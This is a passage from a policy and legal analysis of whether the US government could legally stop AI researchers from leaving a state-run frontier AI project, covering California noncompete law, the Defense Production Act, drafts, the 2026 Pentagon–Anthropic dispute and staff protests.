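A laboratory that wanted the project's researchers could therefore stop messaging them and wait for them to call. That would reduce its risk but might not remove it, since a very large offer to a researcher who called first could still count as inducement. The Netflix decision is also unpublished, so lawyers generally may not cite it as precedent in California.

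In practice, a fixed-term contract may get the employer compensation for an early departure rather than prevent it. Fox sometimes released people early if the competitor gave it something of value. A state-run project could also accept payment, but it would still lose the researcher it wanted to keep.

### Paid leave before a new job

The company could also put a researcher who resigns on garden leave, keeping her at home on full pay until her notice period ends. According to *Garden Leave Provisions in Employment Agreements* (Steinmeyer and Rasnick, 2020), American employers typically use periods of 30 to 90 days and rarely more than six months. The year that Google DeepMind has imposed on some senior staff in London would be unusual in the United States.

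California courts do not seem to have ruled directly on garden leave. The argument in its favour is that it restricts employees only while they are employed, when they owe their employer loyalty anyway. A short, fully paid notice period has a fair chance of being valid on that reasoning. A court would probably be more suspicious of a year without work, because its only effect would be to keep the employee out of the market.

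The clause would be hard to enforce even if it were valid. If the employee ignored the notice period and started at the rival on Monday, the company would have few damages to claim, because it had already told her to stay at home and would save her salary. To keep her from the new job, it would need an order under section 3423, and it would struggle to persuade a judge that it urgently needed services it had just declined.

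Stock that vests over several years would be a simpler way to keep a researcher, as long as the contract did not penalise her for joining a competitor.

### If the government bought the laboratory

The sale-of-business exception could give the government an enforceable noncompete. Under section 16601, an owner who sells all of her interest in a company may promise the buyer not to carry on a similar business in the area where the company operated, as long as the buyer carries on a similar business there. The exception protects the buyer, who has paid for the company's goodwill and would lose part of its value if the seller immediately competed.

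Read literally, the section would let any large company sell each employee one share, buy it back when she left and hold her to a noncompete. The California Court of Appeal called that result absurd in *Bosley Medical Group v. Abramson* (1984). A hair transplant practice had required a newly hired doctor to buy 9 percent of its stock and sell it back if he left. The court called the arrangement a sham and held that the seller's interest must be substantial enough that selling it can be said to transfer the company's goodwill.

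The outcomes of later cases have depended on the details of the deal. In *Hill Medical Corp. v. Wycoff* (2001), which concerned a radiologist, the California Court of Appeal also reviewed a 1992 case about Vacco, a company whose operations manager had sold his shares in a takeover.

| Case | The seller's stake | What the seller received | Noncompete |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bosley* (1984) | 9%, which he had to buy | His $10,000 back, plus 10% a year | Void |
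| *Vacco* (1992) | 3%, the ninth-largest holding | $500,000 in a sale worth about $23 million | Valid |
| *Hill Medical* (2001) | One fourteenth | About $217,000, with nothing for goodwill | Void |

Only the smallest stake in the table supported a valid noncompete. The manager at Vacco, a senior officer, took part in a genuine sale of the whole company at a price that reflected its value. The radiologist had a larger share, but his colleagues were to buy it back at book value, which left out the practice's value as a going concern.

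Lawyers often advise against noncompetes for sellers who own less than about 1 percent of a company, according to Freshfields' *Non Competes in California* (2025). An employee's unexercised stock options do not count as ownership.

Courts in the older cases did not have to decide how to treat a very small shareholding worth millions of dollars. If a laboratory is worth $300 billion, a researcher with 0.01 percent of it holds $30 million in stock. Her percentage looks token, but her payment is sixty times what the manager at Vacco received. *Hill Medical* treats a significant economic investment and a fair market price as signs that goodwill changed hands, which would help the government. The test in *Bosley* is whether she can be said to have transferred the company's goodwill, which is hard to argue for a 0.01 percent holding. Founders and the largest employee shareholders could probably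 give valid promises, but most other researchers probably could not. The outcome for people with small but very valuable holdings is uncertain.

The length of the promise is also limited. In *Fillpoint, LLC v. Maas* (2012), a man had sold his shares in a video game distributor in 2005 and stayed on as an employee. He promised not to compete for three years after the sale and, in his employment contract, for one year after he left. He worked for the three years, resigned, and joined a competitor about six months later. The California Court of Appeal held the one-year promise void because the buyer had already had the full benefit of the three-year promise, which protected the goodwill.

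A clause's purpose matters more than which document contains it. Proskauer's *Blue Mountain Enterprises, LLC v. Owen* (2022) explains that the same court enforced a former owner's promise not to solicit customers, even though it was in his employment agreement, because it was tied to the transfer of his interest. But a noncompete that starts when the person leaves looks like an ordinary employee's noncompete. Freshfields therefore advises buyers to start the term on the date of the sale, and reports that lawyers regard three or four years as the practical limit. A government that bought a laboratory in January 2027 could expect the sellers' noncompetes to expire by about January 2031. Anyone it hired after the purchase would have no shares to sell and so could not give such a promise.

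A company that sells AI worldwide could perhaps justify a worldwide restriction, but the buyer would take a risk by asking for one, because California judges strike down a clause that is too broad rather than narrowing it. A promise limited to the United States would be safer and would still cover nearby rivals.

The government might prefer to buy only part of the laboratory and leave the staff with some of their stock. In 2024 a California appeals court held that when owners sell part of a business and keep a significant interest, judges should ask whether the noncompete is reasonable, according to Proskauer's *Samuelian v. Life Generations Healthcare, LLC* (2024). That ruling might help the government bind founders who kept large holdings. The court also suggested that a noncompete tied to the sale of 1 percent of a business would probably be void, so the ruling is unlikely to help bind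 ordinary staff.

The condition that the buyer carry on a like business could be especially hard for a state-run project to meet. If the government closed the laboratory's commercial products and used its models only for defence, a former shareholder could argue that the old business no longer existed and no goodwill was left to protect. The government would answer that developing frontier models was the business. No court seems to have ruled on a comparable purchase by a government.

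### A resignation in month eight

A researcher signs a three-year contract with the project's contractor in San Francisco, starting on 1 January 2027, at $1.5 million a year. A recruiter from a rival laboratory contacts her that summer. She resigns at the end of August, with 28 months left on the contract, and plans to join the rival the following week.

The contractor cannot force her to return. If it has to pay $2 million a year for someone of equal ability, it can claim the extra $500,000 a year for 28 months, or about $1.2 million. If it promotes a cheaper colleague instead, it may recover almost nothing. The rival can promise to pay whatever she owes, as Netflix did.

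If she is an ordinary member of a large team, the case probably ends there. If she leads work that nobody else can do, the contractor can ask a judge to bar her from working for the rival until 31 December 2029. She would have a serious argument that section 16600 forbids such an order, and judges are reluctant to take away someone's living. The contractor also has a good claim against the rival, whose recruiter approached her first, and might obtain an order against further recruiting. That order would help the contractor keep its other staff, but it would not bring her back. Most likely, she changes jobs and the companies settle for money.

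Now suppose she had co-founded the laboratory and owned 2 percent of it. On 1 January 2027 the government bought all the shares at full market price, and she promised not to work for a competitor in the United States for three years. When she resigns in August, the promise also has 28 months to run. This time the government can ask a judge to enforce a noncompete that the statute allows, without having to prove that she is unique or that section 16600 permits an order during a fixed term. It would have a good chance of succeeding if it was still carrying on a similar business.

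Small changes to these facts could free her from the promise. If she had held only unexercised options, she would have sold nothing. If the three years had started on the day she resigned, the promise would probably be void as an employee's noncompete. If she had owned 0.01 percent of the company, she would have a strong but untested case against enforcement.

### Moving the project to another state

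The government could avoid some of these limits by placing the project in a state that enforces noncompetes, such as Texas or Florida. That would work best for people who already live there or who sign their contracts after moving. California's ban would generally still protect staff who kept working from California.

The difficult cases would involve people who moved to Texas, signed a noncompete and later returned to San Francisco to join a rival. As the DraftKings case showed, a court outside California may enforce such a clause, so the contractor would have good reason to sue first, in Texas.

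The larger difficulty is that a researcher in San Francisco could refuse the project's request to move and join a rival in the city before signing a new noncompete. If her contract had no fixed term, she would owe the project nothing for leaving. The noncompetes would bind only the people who agreed to relocate, who would probably be the least likely to leave anyway.

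## Whether federal power could hold staff where contracts cannot

The federal government might be able to avoid California's ban on noncompetes without moving a project to Texas. Valid federal law overrides state law when the two conflict, and states have little power over federal agencies. But the government needs a federal rule to replace the ban, and as of December 2026 no federal statute generally stops a civilian scientist from leaving one American company for another. Congress could probably delay such a move by law, but it could not make leaving a crime.

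### Whether section 16600 binds the federal government

Section 16600 probably does not apply to a researcher employed by a federal agency as a civil servant. The Supreme Court has held since *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819) that states may not control the federal government's operations, a principle called intergovernmental immunity. Federal statutes and personnel rules, rather than state contract law, set most of the terms of civil servants' employment.

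But those rules let a civil servant resign whenever she likes, and no statute gives agencies a general power to impose noncompetes on their scientists. An agency can pay a recruitment bonus in return for up to four years of service. If it pays for a long training course, it can also require the employee to stay for three times the length of the course, so six months of training would commit her to 18 months of service. If she leaves early, she may owe the agency money, but she can still join a rival immediately.

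Most frontier researchers work for companies, so a project might instead pay a contractor. Unless Congress clearly allows it, a state may not regulate the federal government directly or treat its contractors worse than other employers. In *United States v. Washington* (2022), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a Washington State law that made it easier for people who had worked at Hanford, a former nuclear weapons site, to claim compensation for illness. The law broke this rule because it covered only those who worked there for the United States, directly or through a contractor.

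Section 16600 covers private employers generally, so applying it to a federal contractor does not single out federal work. It also regulates the contractor's agreement with its staff rather than the government itself. A federal project's contractor in San Francisco should therefore expect the ban to apply.

The contractor's best reply would be to cite a case that California lost in the same year. The state had banned private prisons, including those that hold immigrants for the federal government. An enlarged panel of the Ninth Circuit held that the ban was probably invalid for those prisons because it would have stopped the government from using the contractors it had chosen. A ban on noncompetes interferes much less, because the government can still choose its contractor and the contractor can still do the research, although it may lose staff.

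The answer may differ on a federal enclave, where the state has given the federal government exclusive power to make law. The Supreme Court drew this distinction in two milk cases it decided on the same day in 1943. It let Pennsylvania enforce its minimum price against a dealer supplying an army camp, because the state had kept its authority over the land and Congress had not clearly displaced the price rule. But it held that California could not punish a dairy for selling cheap milk to the military at Moffett Field, south of San Francisco, because the state had given up its authority there.

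Moving a project to a federal enclave might not remove the ban. State laws in force when the state gave up the land generally continue there as federal law, while later ones apply only if Congress allows it. California voided noncompetes in 1872, decades before Moffett Field existed, so the basic rule may well have survived there. The penalties and rights to sue that the state added between 2023 and 2025 probably do not apply. A contractor could also argue that *Edwards*, the 2008 decision against even narrow noncompetes, came too late to apply there. No court seems to have decided the point.

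Federal ownership alone does not make a site a federal enclave, and a state can keep some of its authority over land it hands to the federal government. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory is on land owned by the University of California. Google has offices on land it leases from NASA at Moffett Field, so a dispute over an engineer there might depend on which powers the state kept over that plot.

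### The threat against Anthropic

The Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the President direct private industry for national defence, looks at first like the federal rule the government needs. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic, whose contract with the Pentagon barred the use of its AI model, Claude, for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Hegseth had directed in January that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". He met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms.

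The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) explained in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that Title I of the Act lets the government move its own order to the front of a company's queue, so Anthropic would have to serve the Pentagon before other customers. Agencies do this regularly, and its legality is well established. Title I also lets the President make a company accept a contract, and allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he thinks necessary. The government used these broader powers to ration metals during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic, but they remain largely untested.

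In Rozenshtein's analysis, the strength of the threat depended on whether the Pentagon wanted an existing product or a new one. If it wanted the existing Claude without the contractual limits, it could argue it was buying the same model on different terms. Anthropic could answer that it did not sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone. An order to retrain the model without its safety limits would look more like a demand for a new product, which the Act does not clearly authorise. The Act's regulations normally let a company refuse an order for something it does not supply.

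Either order would have bound the company, but engineers who objected could still have resigned. Anthropic would then have had to do the work with the people who remained.

The Pentagon then instead designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in letters dated 3 March, the first time it had applied that label to an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). The label restricts the use of Claude by the military and its contractors. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. A judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful in August. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other by two to one, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense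 Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic has asked that court to reconsider.

None of this settled what the Defense Production Act allows. Rozenshtein noted that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat was credible enough to change the company's behaviour. Such a threat works less well on researchers, who can take another job more easily than a company can change its business.

### What the Act says about employment

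The wording of the Defense Production Act is a serious obstacle for a government that wants to keep staff from leaving. Section 4511 of the U.S. Code, *Priority in contracts and orders*, gives the President power over "contracts or orders (other than contracts of employment)". The President therefore cannot use it to put an employment contract ahead of others or to make anyone accept one. Congress included the same exclusion, in the same words, in the original Act in 1950.

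The power to allocate is in a separate clause that covers "materials, services, and facilities" and does not repeat the exclusion. Congress added "services" in 1991. Another section defines services to include any effort needed to develop a critical technology. A determined government lawyer could argue that training a frontier model is such an effort, and that a researcher's labour is therefore a service the President may allocate to the project.

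No court appears to have ruled on this argument, but it would very probably fail. It would let the President do under one clause what the clause before it forbids. The original Act had separate parts on labour disputes and on wages and prices, and Congress let them expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Under a later provision, the Act does not authorise wage controls without a further vote of Congress. The major questions doctrine, which a Florida judge applied to the FTC's noncompete rule, also weakens the argument. And because people who defy an order under the Act can go to prison, an order to stay in a job would raise a Thirteenth Amendment problem.

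The Act could still make a rival laboratory less attractive. The President could direct chips or data centre capacity to the project, which would leave a researcher free to join another laboratory but short of computing power there. However, to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, he must first find that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting that market.

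The government could also use the Act to revive the no-poach agreement, though this would be a novel use of the power. The Act allows the government to sponsor voluntary agreements among companies, as the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains. Companies that follow such an agreement have a defence against antitrust claims, including claims under similar state laws, but it is uncertain whether section 16600 counts as such a law. Laboratories could in theory promise not to recruit the project's staff. The Attorney General would first have to find that no agreement less harmful to competition would serve the purpose. The promise would bind only the companies that joined, so a start-up that refused to sign could still recruit those staff.

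The Act also allows for a reserve of industry executives whom the government can call into service, but they are volunteers.

All of this assumes that the Act stays in force. Congress had extended most of it to 30 September 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026). On 2 September, the President signed a funding law that moved the date to 11 December (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law*, 2026; text in Congressional Record, 2026). The Act was therefore still available in October, when the President used it to support oil production (Jeyaretnam, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*, 2026). In early December, it was due to expire within days unless Congress extended it again.

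A short lapse would not be unusual, since the Act also lapsed in October and November 2025. During a lapse, agencies cannot issue new priority-rated contracts, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. A few provisions do not expire, including the one on voluntary agreements. A bill before the House would renew the rest until 2031, but would let the President use the first title, even to put a project's orders first, only in a declared emergency or disaster. A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April 2026.

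### Duties that continue after a secret job

A federal project would probably classify some of its work and require many researchers to hold security clearances. People who leave such jobs still owe the government several duties, most of which restrict what they may say, whom they may lobby or which foreign employers they may help.

In 1977, former CIA officer Frank Snepp broke a promise to the agency by publishing a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for review. The government did not claim in court that the book contained secrets, but in *Snepp v. United States* (1980) the Supreme Court made him hand over everything he had earned from it. A researcher who signed a similar promise could have to submit her papers and talks for review for the rest of her life, but the promise would not stop her from joining a rival.

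But secrecy could make her less useful to a rival. If the government classified the project's methods for training models, she could go to prison for revealing them to colleagues not cleared to know them. The rival would get her general skill but could not lawfully get the project's recent discoveries. This resembles trade secret law, except that prosecutors would enforce it instead of the old employer, and the tacit knowledge that Gilson described would be just as hard to police.

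Congress has gone further for intelligence staff. Under section 3073a of title 50, people who held certain sensitive posts may not do intelligence, military or security work for most foreign governments for 30 months after leaving. For a few countries, including China and Russia, the ban is permanent. The law restricts employment itself and carries criminal penalties, but it covers only work for foreign governments, so it would not stop a move from a government project to an American laboratory.

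The main federal ethics law for former officials, section 207 of title 18, limits their dealings with the government. Someone who worked personally on a particular contract may never try to influence officials about it on behalf of a new employer. Senior officials may not lobby their old agency for a year. A former project scientist could join a rival the day after leaving and build its models, as long as she did not represent it in the dealings the law restricts.

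A procurement law comes closer to a noncompete. It bars certain officials who choose a contractor or manage a contract worth more than $10 million from taking pay from that contractor for a year. But the ban is meant to prevent corruption, so it covers the wrong company for the purpose of retaining staff. An official who managed the project's main contract could still join the contractor's competitor.

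In October 2022, the Commerce Department barred American citizens, permanent residents and companies from helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips without a licence. Some Americans at Chinese chip companies had to stop their work or leave their jobs. The rule shows that an agency can quickly make particular jobs unlawful for people who never had a clearance or signed a promise. But the rule rested on a statute covering exports and support for foreign activities, and a scientist who moves between two laboratories in San Francisco exports nothing. If she is not a citizen or permanent resident, separate export rules may limit which technology either employer can show her, but they do not require her to stay with either one.

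### A noncompete made by Congress

The President could not easily fill the gap by executive order. When Harry Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court held that neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him the power to do so. An order forbidding private laboratories to hire the project's staff would also lack legal authority unless a statute authorized it.

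Congress has broad power over interstate commerce, and laboratories sell their models across the country. It could therefore pass a statute that made the project's noncompetes valid despite any state law, or that barred former staff from certain jobs even if they had signed nothing. If the statute expressly displaced state law, it would override section 16600, and California judges would have to enforce the federal restriction.

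Researchers would have few constitutional arguments against a narrow version. When a law regulates economic activity, courts generally ask only whether it is a rational means to a legitimate end. A noncompete also does not force researchers to work for the project, because they can take a different job or stay at home. A one-year ban for people who had accepted access to classified training methods would probably survive a challenge. The 30-month ban on former intelligence staff working for foreign governments is a helpful but imperfect precedent, because most people have more sympathy for that rule than for one against joining an American company.

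A broader statute would be less likely to survive a court challenge. If it barred everyone at a nationalised laboratory from all AI work for five years, it would cover people who had joined when the laboratory was private and had never seen anything secret. They could argue that Congress was punishing them for resigning, or leaving them no realistic choice but to stay. Courts usually defer to Congress on defence, so they might still uphold the statute, but that is far from certain.

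Congress could soften the restriction by paying people while it applies to them. If researchers left at the rate Californian computer workers changed employers in the 1990s, a project with 1,000 researchers would lose about 280 a year. Paying each one who left $1.5 million to stay out of rival laboratories for a year would cost about $420 million a year. The federal government could afford that more easily than a start-up could. But the researchers would be idle, so the project would be paying only to slow its competitors.

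A federal law restricting departures could come too late, because Congress usually takes months to pass a bill and staff who opposed it could leave before it took effect. To cover them, Congress would have to restrict people who had already left, which would make the law harder to defend.

### Job controls in the Second World War

The United States restricted job changes on a large scale during the Second World War. President Roosevelt created the War Manpower Commission in April 1942 to distribute workers among the armed forces, industry and farms. That September the commission announced controls on workers in lumber and metal mining in western states, who were leaving for better-paid jobs in shipyards and aircraft factories. In 1943 it extended controls to essential industries across the country.

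Under the 1943 rules, an employer generally could not hire anyone who had worked in an essential job in the previous 60 days unless the worker had a "statement of availability" from the old employer or the government's employment service. Workers could get one if, for example, their employer had dismissed them or was not making full use of their skills. Quitting without one was not a crime, but the worker might have to wait 60 days for another essential job, and a man of military age could also lose his draft exemption.

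A modern version could require other AI laboratories to get the government's permission before hiring anyone who had worked on the project in the past year. This would be easier to enforce than a rule binding thousands of individuals, because the government would have to police only a handful of companies. The contractor would not have to sue its own researchers, and the rule would apply whether or not they had signed a valid contract.

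The wartime rules are a weaker precedent than they look. They rested on emergency powers in a declared war, and the Supreme Court never decided whether they were lawful. The delay they imposed was also short, and the government wanted nearly everyone to keep working. Losing a year of AI research is much worse for a scientist than losing two months' pay was for a miner. Outside a major war, a court would want much clearer authority from Congress and might scrutinize a long ban more closely.

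Roosevelt asked Congress in 1944 and again in January 1945 for a national service law that could direct civilians to particular jobs. The House passed a bill to hold men of military age in essential work, but the Senate rejected the final version that April. Congress thus refused to conscript civilian labour even when about twelve million Americans were in uniform. The commission's controls ended with the war in August.

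### The Thirteenth Amendment

The Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery and "involuntary servitude" in 1865, except as punishment for a crime. It applies to private employers as well as governments. In 1988 the Supreme Court described involuntary servitude as work compelled by force, the threat of force, or legal coercion. A law that sent a researcher to prison for resigning would clearly be legal coercion.

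An advance payment does not change this, as *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911) shows. Alonzo Bailey, a Black farm worker in Alabama, agreed to work for a year at $12 a month and received $15 in advance. He left after little more than a month without repaying the money. Alabama law treated that as evidence of intent to defraud his employer and did not let him testify about his intent. A court convicted him, and he faced 136 days of hard labour if he did not pay the fine and costs. The Supreme Court struck the law down because a state may not use criminal punishment to make someone work off a debt.

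The same principle applies to a signing bonus, though it is a much larger advance. If a researcher takes $1.2 million and leaves early, Congress may let the project sue her for the part she has not earned, but it may not threaten her with prison for quitting. Congress could still punish real fraud, such as taking the bonus while planning to leave at once, but the government would have to prove that plan with evidence beyond her departure.

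In *Pollock v. Williams* (1944), the Court reached the same result for a Florida worker who had accepted a $5 advance and failed to do the work. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a worker's usual protection against bad pay or treatment is "the right to change employers". The Court announced the decision that April, while the War Manpower Commission was restricting job changes throughout the country. Jackson's words remain the best text for AI researchers to cite against federal limits on changing jobs, but the case concerned criminal punishment, and he did not say that every limit on a worker's choice of employer was unconstitutional.

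A noncompete falls between these cases and ordinary regulation. It bars a researcher from certain jobs, whereas Alabama's law required Bailey to work for a particular employer. But if the restriction covered every job she was qualified for, lasted for years and came with no pay, it could in practice keep her at the project, and a judge might then treat it as compulsion. A short, paid restriction would be much safer legally. No Supreme Court decision draws the line between the two.

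The Thirteenth Amendment has never covered every kind of compelled service. In 1897 the Court allowed the arrest of merchant sailors who had deserted their ship, reasoning that the law had always treated sailors differently. Congress abolished imprisonment for that offence in 1915, and a modern court seems very unlikely to extend the exception to programmers. In 1916 the Court upheld a Florida law that made men work on the roads for six days a year or pay for a substitute, calling such work a duty that citizens owed to the state. The most important exception today is military service.

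### Drafting researchers

In the *Selective Draft Law Cases* (1918), the Supreme Court held that the wartime draft was not involuntary servitude. A drafted soldier cannot resign, and a military court can imprison her for leaving her post. A draft is therefore the only compulsory measure considered here that could clearly keep someone at work against her will.

In 1950 Congress authorised a special draft of doctors and dentists, including many too old for the ordinary draft, because the armed forces were short of them in the Korean War. In 1953 the Supreme Court considered a drafted psychiatrist's complaint and did not question Congress's power to select people by profession. A law drafting people with experience of training large AI models would follow the same pattern.

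During the Second World War, the Army also assigned drafted scientists and other soldiers with technical training to the Special Engineer Detachment, which worked on the atomic bomb. By August 1945 about 1,800 of them were at Los Alamos, a laboratory that the University of California ran under contract. This is a closer precedent for an AI project than drafting infantry, but most of these soldiers were young technicians and recent students. The senior physicists who led the work were mainly civilians who had chosen to come.

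The government would need a new law to draft anyone today, because its authority to call up new draftees ended in 1973, although men must still register. A draft of AI researchers that excluded women would leave out many of the people the project needed and invite a challenge under the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. The Supreme Court upheld men-only registration in 1981 because women could not then serve in combat, but now they can.

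The government could more easily defend drafting researchers into the armed forces than into a company. The 1918 decision would support the Army in paying a researcher as a soldier and assigning her to a military laboratory. If Congress instead made her a civilian employee of a profitable contractor and forbade her to quit, she would have a strong objection under *Bailey* and *Pollock*. No court has decided a case about scientists drafted to work for a company's profit. The atomic bomb project does not settle the question, because a university ran the laboratory and nobody sold the product.

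Voluntary military service avoids most of these problems. Someone who accepts a commission agrees to serve for a period, and the armed forces may refuse to release her before it ends. In June 2025 the Army made four technology executives, including people from Meta and OpenAI, part-time lieutenant colonels in its reserve. Under existing law, a project could offer its researchers full-time commissions and would have the power to keep those who accepted. But the researchers would have to take military pay and discipline when San Francisco laboratories were offering millions of dollars and the freedom to resign.

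### The powers compared

The table gives the likely effect of each power on a researcher who wants to leave the project for an American rival. Where no court has ruled, the legal position is inferred from the statutes and cases above.

| Power | Whom it reaches | Could it stop the move? | Legal certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment by a federal agency | Civil servants | No, though she may have to repay a bonus or training costs | High |
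| Noncompete with a contractor in California | The contractor's staff | No, because section 16600 still applies | Fairly high |
| Noncompete with a contractor on a federal enclave | Staff who work on the site | Probably not | Low |
| Defense Production Act, priority power | Companies | No, because the Act excludes employment contracts | High |
| Defense Production Act, allocation of "services" | Companies, and people only on a strained reading | Very probably not | Untested |
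| Secrecy duties | People with access to classified work | No, but they limit what she can share | High |
| Limits on lobbying, foreign government work and help to Chinese chip makers | Former officials, intelligence staff and Americans generally | No | High |
| New federal noncompete, short and paid | Whoever Congress names | Yes, for a limited time | Probably valid |
| New hiring permits on the wartime model | Rival laboratories | Yes, for a limited time | Stronger in a declared war than in peacetime |
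| New law that makes resigning a crime | Civilian staff | No, because a court would strike it down | High |
| New draft into military research | People Congress makes liable for service | Yes, while the service lasts | Draft power settled; use for AI untested |
| Voluntary military commission | People who accept one | Yes, until the agreed service ends | High |

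## How far the freedom to leave would limit a state-run project

No state-run project exists in December 2026. If the government created one, it would have no general power to stop civilian researchers from resigning, but the importance of that freedom would depend on where else they could work. California's noncompete ban protects researchers who move to a competitor, so it wouldn't help them if their field had only one employer left.

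### Proposals for national control

In June 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that the leading laboratories would merge under government leadership. He put the word "voluntarily" in quotation marks, presumably because he expected some pressure. That November, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people at all intellectual work. Lawfare later published an argument for copying the broader Apollo programme instead.

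*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) covers staff in much more detail. It draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists and proposes a partnership between the government and the laboratories, probably under the Department of Energy, with new sites far from any city. Researchers would have to answer detailed questions about their relatives and past travel, accept constant monitoring, and perhaps hand over their phones for inspection. An executive order would let laboratories dismiss people who failed these checks. The published version redacts part of the advice on what else to do with them.

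Other authors have paid less attention to employment. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes seven safeguards for a single government project, including emergency pauses and a board with power over its main decisions, none of which is a plan for keeping staff. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) includes among its open research questions what might persuade laboratories to join a national project and where the main pools of talent are. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that a national project might be the most secure kind, partly because it could set strict personnel standards, but warns that it would concentrate power and alarm other countries.

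In June 2026, Lichtenberg reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (2026) that President Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders were both open to the government owning part of the AI companies. Three days earlier, OpenAI had published its own plan for federal oversight, which Khan examined provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Adam Thierer argued against any government control or ownership in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

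Two later proposals went further. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* recommends turning the two companies into national laboratories if investors abandon them. *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman 2026) proposes seizing the AI companies and giving their wealthy owners "$20 and bus fare". Taken literally, that would also wipe out the stock that keeps many researchers in their jobs. The Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, so stockholders would probably receive more in a real takeover.

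### The argument that coercion defeats itself

In the essay *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard gives the fullest account of how staff departures might affect a state-run project. The essay assumes that a determined government can change any law in its way, and asks what the government would then control. It answers through a fictional continuation of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in February 2026.

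In this scenario, the government forces the company to retrain its model so that it stops refusing military requests. The company obeys, but employees stop working late and start writing memos to protect themselves, so the job takes twice as long. Over the next month three or four essential people leave, probably starting with senior safety researchers, who have strong convictions and can afford to give up their stock. Managers then have to reorganise the teams they left.

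Once investors notice the departures, the company can no longer raise the money it was counting on to pay for the billions of dollars' worth of computing power it has promised to buy. The government guarantees its debts in return for board seats and more classified work, which splits the staff into those with clearances and those without. The share price falls, so people who came for the money leave too. Customers leave as well, and the government ends up in control of a laboratory that has fallen behind its competitors.

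The sequence is plausible, but every step has to lead to the next, and the government could stop pushing at several points. Much of it also has little to do with section 16600, since even an enforceable noncompete would not make anyone work late or reassure an investor. The ban makes the first departures easier, but by jhallard's own account a project in Texas could go wrong in much the same way.

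In 2026 the Pentagon threatened Anthropic and then restricted the use of its products, yet the company was still one of the leading laboratories in December. This is evidence against the idea that a public fight with the government is enough to start the decline. It provides little evidence about the later steps of the argument, because Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and its researchers never had to build something they objected to.

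Google is a test of whether losing a few people slows a laboratory. News that Jeff Dean and his colleagues were leaving in August 2026 broke minutes after staff learned that Demis Hassabis was stepping down as head of Google DeepMind. Google was still among the leaders in December, but models take many months to build, so its autumn releases must have owed much to people who had already left. Fortune (2026) linked DeepMind's troubles to stalled models, missed deadlines and exhausted staff, which suggests that the departures partly resulted from a slowdown.

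### What staff did in 2026

On 27 February, as the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic expired, Google and OpenAI employees were signing an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". It asked both companies to refuse to let the military use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported more than 200 signatures that day, with 176 from Google and 47 from OpenAI, according to Lee (2026). Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* later put the total above 450, and by 10 March it was nearly 900, according to Fortune (2026). More than 100 Google AI employees also wrote to Dean, The Decoder reported.

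Both companies nevertheless agreed to let the Pentagon use their models for any lawful purpose. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) compares Google's decision with its 2018 retreat from Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. About 5 percent of DeepMind's staff had joined an earlier protest in May 2024, according to GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind*.

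| Protest | Signatures | What the company did next |
|---|---|---|
| Google staff against Project Maven, 2018 | Thousands | Did not renew the contract |
| DeepMind staff against military contracts, 2024 | 200 | Removed a public pledge not to develop AI for weapons, in February 2025 |
| Google and OpenAI staff, February and March 2026 | Nearly 900 | Both accepted "any lawful" use; OpenAI promised to renegotiate parts of its deal |
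| Google staff against its classified contract, April and May 2026 | About 1,000 | Kept the contract |

Even if all 900 people who signed in March had worked at Google, they would have made up less than half a percent of its 187,000 employees. The share among AI researchers was probably much higher, but nobody has published it. OpenAI's promise to renegotiate shows that protest still had some effect, though the company also faced a customer boycott.

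Former and current Google staff told Nolan they had less power than in 2018 because layoffs had made people afraid for their jobs and Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists that employees once used to organise. A researcher who objected to the contract also had few places to go, since OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had accepted similar terms, and Anthropic was the only leading laboratory that had refused.

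Some people did resign. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, had left by March. In June, *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reported that a Google director had resigned over the Pentagon contracts. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at DeepMind, had spent months trying to stop Google's deal. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, he describes taking his case to Dean over lunch and to the chief executive by direct message. *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported his resignation in July.

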